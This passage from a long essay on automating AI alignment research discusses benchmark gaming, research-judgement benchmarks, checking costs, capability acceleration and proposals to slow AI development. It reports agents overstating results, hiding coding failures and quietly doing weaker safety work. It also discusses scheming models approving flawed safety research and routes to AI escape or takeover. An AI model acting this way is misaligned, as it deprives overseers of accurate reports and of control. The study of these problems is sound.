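In Anthropic's earlier study of weak-to-strong training, an agent could score well by ignoring the weak teacher, and the one method Anthropic tried on a production model brought no clear gain. Chen and colleagues' study had stronger defences. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. AI monitors checked the code for forbidden data, and the operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden benchmarks. Ten of the 39 methods flagged for cheating had used training data built to imitate a benchmark's format, and none of those ten reached the top three. But the defences partly relied on AI monitors, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

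They also ran an experiment closer to the plan of using each AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on all ten failures together. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%.

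That is a much better result in a production setting than the weak-to-strong method achieved, but the check is weaker because the agents were aiming to do well on the audit conversations, which the main experiments had kept as a separate test. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test or to refuse harmless requests. This rules out two easy ways to cheat, but the training data could still be fitted to this particular auditor. The result also covers only the ten failures, and matching the released model on those is far from matching its alignment overall.

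### A benchmark is not a theorem

A sound proof checker will reject every wrong proof, even if an AI submits 10,000 of them. With an imperfect benchmark, each new attempt is another chance to score well because of a flaw in the benchmark. Suppose that 145 of 150 training methods improve honesty a little, and the other 5 score higher by teaching the model behavior that the benchmark wrongly counts as honest. Choosing the method with the top score means choosing one of the 5. Easy checking let the agents beat the researchers, but it also lets them try more methods, which makes this mistake more likely.

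Using several benchmarks from different sources makes this harder, as does keeping one hidden, but the benchmarks may share a flaw. The agents' methods were also often alike. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that approach had a defect that none of the benchmarks measured, nearly every candidate would have it.

Mathematicians can also settle a theorem's statement once. They had argued about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture for years, so nobody had to work out what the question was when the disproof arrived. Alignment benchmarks are newer, and Chen and colleagues point out that they have to be selected again for each model, because tests become too easy as models improve. Their scores also don't show whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which they didn't test, or whether a method damages abilities they didn't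 measure.

Scores for some failures will be accurate but slow to get. An agent can run 150 30-minute trials one after another in about three days. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a task for three days, the same number of trials takes more than a year. Chen and colleagues expect this to make alignment progress slower than capabilities progress, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AIs to predict which methods will work, so that developers run only the most promising long experiments.

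Other failures have no score for the agents to improve, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on past generations, whose failures are already known, to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier ones. They also propose a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. The forecaster would be least reliable for kinds of failure that no earlier model had shown, and nobody can use the tool until someone has recognised the first example.

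## Research that has to be judged without an answer key

Benchmarks scored every training method that Chen and colleagues' agents tried, but no program can score a decision about which failures are worth working on. To judge such decisions by AI, researchers usually have to compare them with the decisions of experts, who often disagree with one another.

### Choosing between research proposals

A team that spends four months on a poor question has wasted most of that time, even if it does the work well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers do.

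The researchers started with 93 proposals that people at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. One question is about a team whose defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) score well in tests but fail against new attacks after release. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, partly by the model, left 45 questions with three proposals each. One of the 135 proposals is to measure whether an AI can attack a monitoring system more easily after working inside it, where it can observe details such as how long each reply takes.

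Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four per question. Each scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were, then discussed disagreements with one of the others and revised the scores.

Baig and colleagues turned only a few of these judgements into test questions. They kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

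To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from other researchers who had judged the same proposals without discussing them with the first researcher. These scores matched the first researcher's preference 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right. The others scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest agents at the time.

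Even the 60% could be luck. If 19 models each chose at random, the chance that at least one would agree with the researchers on at least 60% of 92 pairs is about one in two. But Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum. Longer reasoning also helped when it had to score each proposal separately, raising its result from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both versions of the test, so Fable 5 may well have some real ability here.

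Baig and colleagues found that some errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the models' instructions warned against this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but 60% overall. It must therefore have got only about 4 right of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A developer could easily make the same change, but would first need human preferences that reveal the problem.

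An earlier test, *TastyBench* (2025), judged research projects by how quickly their papers gathered citations rather than by opinions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were about equally ineffective at predicting this. Anyone can count citations, but they measure attention, which a paper can also get for being wrong.

### How much the researchers agreed

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons between proposals, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. It reached 68% for these, but they made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons. For most pairs of proposals, the researchers' preferences were therefore not a usable standard for grading a model.

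This doesn't mean that they were guessing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each researcher picks it with probability a, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Two researchers then agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement can be a good deal lower than accuracy. Researchers who are right 62% of the time would agree on 53% of pairs, and those who are right 87% of the time would agree on 77%.

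Errors in the labels also make the gap between models and people look smaller than it is. If the benchmark's labels are right 87% of the time, a perfect judge would score only 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. Correcting the researchers' score in the same way would widen their lead over Fable 5 from 17 points to 23.

These estimates all depend on the researchers' mistakes being unrelated. If the researchers share a mistaken view of which techniques will work, they will agree more often without being right more often. For example, physicists in 1880 would have agreed strongly about which proposals for studying the aether were the most promising, even though the aether does not exist.

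Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 11% of disagreements came from confusing text and unclear instructions. More time or better writing could fix most of these. But in 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new models. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Experiments might eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but they can't settle how much weight each of these criteria should get.

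The researchers also worked quickly. They had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about 10 minutes per proposal. One reader of the study doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion, and had the same doubt about the models, which reasoned briefly and couldn't search the web. Another objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models couldn't. One of the study's authors agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, but expected a reasoning model to use its thinking time better than a simulated conversation would.

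TASTE therefore measures first impressions. A research lead choosing a project for a team would read more, ask the proposer questions and perhaps run a small trial first. Models might do better or worse than people under those conditions.

Collecting even these impressions took about an hour of expert time per pair. Four researchers each spent half an hour on every question, or 90 hours in total, to produce 92 usable pairs. That time doesn't include doing any of the proposed research.

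The standard becomes even less reliable if the experts work with AI. In Anthropic's randomised trial *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one option at certain decisions, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

Often more than one option was reasonable, so following the agent may have done little harm. But if a developer built a benchmark like TASTE from the choices of people using an agent this way, the agent could match those choices 86% of the time even if it had picked its preferences at random. The developer could easily mistake the high agreement for a sign of the agent's good judgement when it reflected people's deference. To avoid this, experts would have to record their own view before seeing the agent's.

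### Rejecting flawed plans

Experts may find it easier to agree on whether a planned experiment can test its hypothesis at all. A plan might fail to do so because, for example, it compares a new method only with a weak alternative or lets test questions leak into the training data. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models notice such flaws before anyone has run the experiment.

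Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference whose reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall quality. They kept papers on which the reviewers broadly agreed and left out those with middling scores. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. The final set has 1,099 proposals, with 641 labeled sound and 458 labeled flawed based on the reviewers' scores.

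On average, the 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the flawed ones. About 42% of all the proposals were flawed. At these rates, about 37% of the approved ones would be too, so the models' approval only slightly lowers the chance that a proposal is flawed.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The models approved 20% of the flawed proposals and 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, rejecting 72% of the flawed proposals while still accepting 66% of the sound ones. In the simple model's terms, the stricter instructions raised the detection rate, but mostly by making the models reject more sound proposals too.

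Unlike the models, the reviewers saw the finished papers, so some of the flaws they marked down may have become visible only in the results. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same information the models had. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged flawed. Most of the problem therefore seems real, though only one researcher judged each proposal, and another might have disagreed.

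In this study, the reviewers caught the flaws after the authors had run their experiments and written them up, when finding a flaw wastes the most work. The 12 experts showed that people can judge plans earlier, but Ho and colleagues lacked the resources to have them judge all 1,099.

AI does better at commenting on a paper than at deciding whether to trust it. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished papers with reviews by well-paid experts. In blind comparisons, former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases.

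The two results are compatible. An author can check ten comments and ignore the three that are wrong, so a review can be useful even if its writer is a poor judge of whether the paper is sound. A researcher who relies on AI to decide which of 1,000 plans to run can't filter out its mistakes this way. Editors may also prefer a thorough review that misses the one error that matters.

### Judging whole projects

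The two trials in Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, described at the beginning, had unusually good checkers. The people who rejected the agents' manuscripts had already written papers on the same questions, so they knew what an answer looked like. The check took far more work than the hours they spent reading the manuscripts, because it also depended on their earlier research.

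Such checkers exist only for questions that people have already answered. If a developer uses agents for a question nobody has worked on, the reviewer starts with little more than the manuscript.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a trial with a similar design in October 2026 (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

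Even with a score in this case, only a comparison with the human method showed how little the models had achieved. Suppose the human method raises a score from 50 to 70. An agent that achieves 15% of that gain reaches 53 and can truthfully report an improvement. A reviewer who didn't know that 70 was possible might think 53 was a good result, and a perfect replication would only confirm the score.

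Epoch AI's trial also shows how quickly this kind of check becomes unreliable. Two newer models that the group tried already had information about the human method. They did better but didn't fully solve the task, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better research ability. To test each new generation fairly, researchers need a new discovery that the models have no information about.

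Both trials were small and used models that were not the newest by December 2026, so they don't give a failure rate for AI research in general. In both, though, someone who already knew a good answer had to judge the work.

### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

A reviewer also has to know what the agent did. Redwood Research's complaint, described earlier, was that AIs oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found something similar when it reviewed how companies' agents behave. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to. METR didn't know of any agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, so the behaviour looks more like cutting corners than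 scheming. It can mislead a reviewer just as well, though.

The problem continues in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on what it calls blocker deception. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen notes that the report's headline gives no baseline. The figure could therefore mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. It also can't be combined with the 29% that Bowkis and colleagues quote for GPT-5.5, which comes from a test with impossible tasks.

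How much a reviewer can trust an agent's report of success depends on how often the agent fails as well as how often it hides a failure. Suppose an agent fails at 20 of 100 tasks and hides a tenth of those failures. It reports 82 tasks as finished, and 2 of those reports are false. If a newer agent takes on 100 harder tasks, fails at 50 and hides a fifth of those failures, it reports 60 as finished, and 10 of those reports are false. The chance that a report of success is false has risen from about 2% to 17%, although the rate of hiding has only doubled.

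With code, the developer can catch many of these cases with little effort by rerunning the tests and reading the changes, as Owen recommends. An agent's claim to have "found no evidence of scheming" is much harder to check. The reviewer would have to reconstruct where the agent looked and how hard, which is what the cryptographers wanted AI companies to document for their failed attacks.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees a more general problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression, but if it's right, the model would be especially awkward for a developer who uses AI graders on research that people can't easily judge. OpenAI also reported in November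 2026 that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without saying so.

### Whether the gap is growing

Production has clearly sped up wherever people can check the answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

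The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons depend on estimates of how long people take to do the tasks, and a plausible systematic error in those estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

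People who work with the models have sped up too. In a pilot experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. A script's running time is about as easy to check as a research result can be. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much.

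METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", as quoted in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if an evaluation can pass the bar without being worth running.

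In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is close to the conceptual research that worries Carlsmith most.

METR's evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show whether judgement is improving more slowly than output. The two are hard to compare because time horizons are measured in hours, whereas "borderline above the bar" is the verdict of a few expert readers. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

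SoundnessBench allows a direct comparison between model generations because every model judged the same proposals. Each score below averages the rejection and acceptance rates, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Flawed proposals rejected, ordinary instructions | Sound proposals accepted, ordinary instructions | Score, ordinary instructions | Score, strict instructions |
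|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 99% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 98% | 56% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 96% | 61% | 63% |

With ordinary instructions, each company's newer model is a better judge than its older one, and GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4o. With strict instructions, neither newer model is better than its predecessor, and GPT-5.4's score falls to 50% because it rejects everything. A developer could therefore lose all of this progress by changing the wording of the instructions.

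The proposals in this test, which came from papers by human researchers, also stayed the same, so their flaws did not get subtler as the models improved. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a fixed checker caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger. A similar experiment on research plans would have each new model write the proposals as well as judge them.

TASTE gives the least encouraging comparison. Apart from Fable 5, models released between late 2025 and August 2026 showed no clear upward trend. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with three newer models. Two scored near chance (50%), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A below-chance score could be bad luck, or the model may consistently pick what the researchers disliked, as Fable 5 seems to have done on proposals that answered the same question.

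If judgement stays flat while time horizons double every few months, the gap between the two is growing. But TASTE is too small to show that judgement is flat. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the true margin is probably larger because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. A model whose real accuracy had improved from 50% to 58% could easily score the same as its predecessor.

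Judgement currently lags behind production. Models that can do days of engineering still approve most flawed plans under ordinary instructions, and experts often can't agree on which proposals are better. The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Models are getting better at judgement on both SoundnessBench and METR's evaluation-design task, and TASTE's results don't rule out such improvement.

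Human judgement is a separate difficulty because it doesn't improve with each model release. Each usable pair in TASTE took about an hour of expert time, and producing one will take roughly as long next year. If agents write ten times as many proposals, researchers may have to rely on a model to choose which ones they read.

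## Whether the useful-but-safe band narrows

The plan to automate alignment research could work even if human judgement stays slow while AI's output grows, as long as the useful-but-safe band stays open. The effort of checking affects the two ends of the band differently.

### The two edges

The lower edge of the band is the level of capability at which AI speeds up alignment research a lot, even after counting the time people spend checking its work. The upper edge is the level at which a system could cause a catastrophe despite the precautions around it.

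The band is based on the "sweet spot" idea in Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, which calls these precautions countermeasures. They include secure computers and monitoring for rogue AI activity, and better countermeasures raise the band's upper edge.

Below that edge, people are safe because the AI can't take over, whatever its motives. Carlsmith calls the region above it the "spicy zone", where people depend on AIs choosing not to take over. He expects that anyone who builds superintelligence will probably have to enter this zone, and will need to have made enough progress on AI motives by then.

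He describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capabilities research, which produces still better AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely improves safety work, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The second loop has to keep ahead of the first or hold it back.

Carlsmith sees several ways this could go wrong. There may be no sweet spot, because any AI that could help enough could also take over. Developers may pass through the sweet spot too quickly to benefit. Or they may have enough time but fail to get useful work out of the AIs, for example because nobody can tell good safety research from bad.

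### What costlier checking does to the band

Suppose a piece of alignment research takes 100 hours of human work without AI, and each new generation of AI leaves people less to do by hand. People always check the AI's part thoroughly enough to keep undetected errors acceptably rare. Suppose also that a fourfold speed-up counts as a lot, and that the sixth generation could defeat the countermeasures.

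| Generation | Hours left to do by hand | Speed-up, constant checking time | Speed-up, slowly rising checking time | Speed-up, quickly rising checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.4 (10 hours) | 1.4 (10 hours) | 1.4 (10 hours) |
| 2 | 30 | 2.5 (10 hours) | 2.4 (12 hours) | 2.2 (15 hours) |
| 3 | 12 | 4.5 (10 hours) | 3.7 (15 hours) | 2.9 (22 hours) |
| 4 | 5 | 6.7 (10 hours) | 4.3 (18 hours) | 2.9 (30 hours) |
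| 5 | 2 | 8.3 (10 hours) | 4.3 (21 hours) | 2.4 (40 hours) |

If checking always takes 10 hours, the useful-but-safe band runs from the third generation to the fifth, and each generation helps more than the last. If checking time rises slowly, the band starts at the fourth generation, and the fifth adds nothing. If checking time rises quickly, there is no band, and the fifth generation helps less than the third.

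The sixth generation is dangerous in every case, because its ability to defeat the countermeasures doesn't depend on how long people take to check a paper. Slow checking therefore narrows the band by raising its lower edge. It affects the upper edge only indirectly, for example by delaying research that would have improved the countermeasures.

A developer could keep the larger speed-ups by spending only 10 hours on each check, whatever the AI produces. The developer's research would then seem to go as well as in the constant-time column, but more errors would get through.

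### Edges that are hard to locate

A single scale of capability leaves out some problems. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth accepted it as a reasonable simplification but pointed out that safety depends on many things besides capability, including how well a company coordinates its staff. The band's edges also differ between developers, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had considered more complicated versions and chosen simplicity.

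Real AI systems are also much better at some things than others. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts continuous, uneven progress, with no "buffer" between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the wide use of AI agents where the stakes are high. An AI might become very good at breaking into computers, where success is easy to check and so easy to train for, while still bad at choosing safety experiments. The band might not exist for research that depends on such choices, even if it is wide for experimental work.

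It may also be hard to tell where a model stands. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thinks these models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it was still unsure after seeing a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data.

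### The time spent inside the band

The band is a range of capability, so how long developers spend in it depends on both its width and how fast capability improves. Faster progress could leave them less time to check research even if neither edge of the band moves.

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

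Suppose that crossing the band would have taken 12 months at the old speed, and that a thorough review of a new model and its research takes three months. Developers would have had time for four reviews in a row. At twice the speed, they would cross the band in six months and have time for only two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any speed between 1.3 and 3 times the old one, so the crossing could take anywhere from about four to nine months. If progress started at twice the old speed and the speed then doubled every six months, the crossing would take about four and a half months.

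The estimate has serious limitations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica reports that the estimated rate of progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, though he thinks the data on Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

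A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the work each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why. Capability depends on computing power as well as better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

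speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Researchers would need 4 to 9 times as much labour to double or triple this speed with the same computing power. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

With a tenfold speedup, a job that used to take 10 hours takes one, including any time a person spends checking the work, so there is little room for slow checks. The same speedup would be harder to achieve safely in alignment research, which often has no benchmark to catch mistakes that a quick check misses.

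The amount of work to check has grown. Kwa (2026), also at METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa cautions that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, but the code still needs review.

Lifland and colleagues, at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By full automation they mean roughly that a company would rather keep its AI systems as researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. If they are right, developers might have only months to learn how to check research from systems near the upper edge of the useful-but-safe band.

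Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because AI researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't think people could handle that pace.

### The delays announced in November 2026

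Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. At the end of November he announced two steps toward this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company postponed the main training run for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and this period could grow.

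Amodei called Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The postponement is short because Anthropic's other research and development continues.

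Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The limit could be a longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Dewi Gould and J Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

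| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
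| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers keep observing the waits as AI progress accelerates, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment. The waits gain fairly little time because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

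These figures don't measure how much checking people do in the meantime. Constantin reports that more than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety work. If 100 people worked on nothing else for six weeks, they would put in about 12 person-years, even if dangerous capabilities were delayed by only three days. How much that helps depends on what they do. Six weeks might be enough for a useful security review, but a disagreement about whether a test measures deception could easily last longer.

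### Using a weaker model

A developer could give alignment research to an older model whose errors are easier to catch, and perhaps use the newest model to check its work. In the invented example where checking time rises quickly, going back from the fifth generation to the fourth raises the speed-up from 2.4 to 2.9. The experiments on weak generators and strong checkers offer some support for this approach, at least on short problems.

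How much usefulness the developer loses depends on how old a model it uses. If the previous model is only slightly behind, as in Gould and Bostock's estimates, the developer loses little by using it for research, but its errors are probably only slightly easier to catch. A model from a year earlier might make mistakes that are much more obvious, but at the recent rate of doubling in task length that METR measured, it could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model can.

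An older model may also not be useful enough to fall within the band. In the example, no generation reaches a fourfold speed-up when checking time rises quickly, so using a weaker model can limit the losses, but still no model falls within the band. If the newest model is scheming, it may also be unsafe to use as a checker, because it could approve flawed safety work.

The strongest objection to using older models for alignment research is that the developer's other teams and its competitors would still use the newest ones, so capabilities research would advance with better tools than alignment research. Using older models makes most sense if developers also keep the newest model out of capabilities research, as they would under Amodei's waiting period.

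### Giving strong models only checkable work

The developer could instead use its strongest model, but only for work that experiments, proofs or good tests can check. Carlsmith would begin automating alignment research in a similar way. Restricting the model this way avoids the most demanding checks, but the work left to people limits the overall speed-up, as described earlier.

Besides speeding up alignment research, checkable work could also raise the band's upper edge. Carlsmith's examples of AI for safety include securing computer systems, watching for rogue AI activity, and developing rapid tests and vaccines against biological weapons. He thinks AI could radically improve cybersecurity if it could prove that enough important software was secure. An AI that could have escaped through a flaw in that software would then no longer be able to. In the invented example, the sixth generation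 might become safe to use even if alignment research were still as hard to check as before.

I think this is the best argument for the option, because it doesn't require anyone to judge an AI's motives. But some countermeasures are much harder to check than others. For example, a proof can rule out certain flaws in a program but can't show that an AI won't persuade an employee to let it out. Carlsmith also doubts that countermeasures alone can make superintelligence safe.

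Some essential safety questions, including whether the next model is safe to use, still can't be framed in a way that lets anyone check the answers. A developer that counts only checkable results may end up answering these questions based on whatever was easiest to measure.

### Slowing development

Slowing AI development gives people more time in the useful-but-safe band without changing the capability levels at which it begins and ends. They could use that time to repeat important experiments, train more reviewers and work through disagreements. The main drawback is a delay to AI's benefits, which Amodei expects to include cures for most major diseases.

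If checking improves mainly because AI checkers get better, slower AI progress also means slower improvement in checking. Carlsmith acknowledges that heavy restraint would cut safety work off from more capable AI help. Slowing down therefore helps most with the parts of checking that take people time, and least if the only thing missing is a stronger AI checker.

For the same reason, Carlsmith sees a case for saving a slowdown until AI is inside the band, when it can use the extra time to do a lot of safety work. But he doesn't think the case is conclusive. A developer that races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment may not do so in time, and practising restraint earlier could make it easier later.

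The strongest objection is that competitors may not wait. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that moves at the same speed. If the company halves its speed and the rival doesn't, the rival catches up after six months and may reach the upper edge first. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal. A rival's speed therefore depends partly on the leader's, so the example above exaggerates how quickly the rival would catch up. The argument applies less to a rival that makes most of its own advances.

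How serious the objection is also depends on how long checking takes. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

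Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to both slow capabilities research and support safety research. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to capabilities research. In one of their examples, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the rest goes to serving customers, so the company could still earn money from its existing models.

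They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. That is far longer than any delay in the table, but they think it most likely wouldn't prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more lasting agreement in place.
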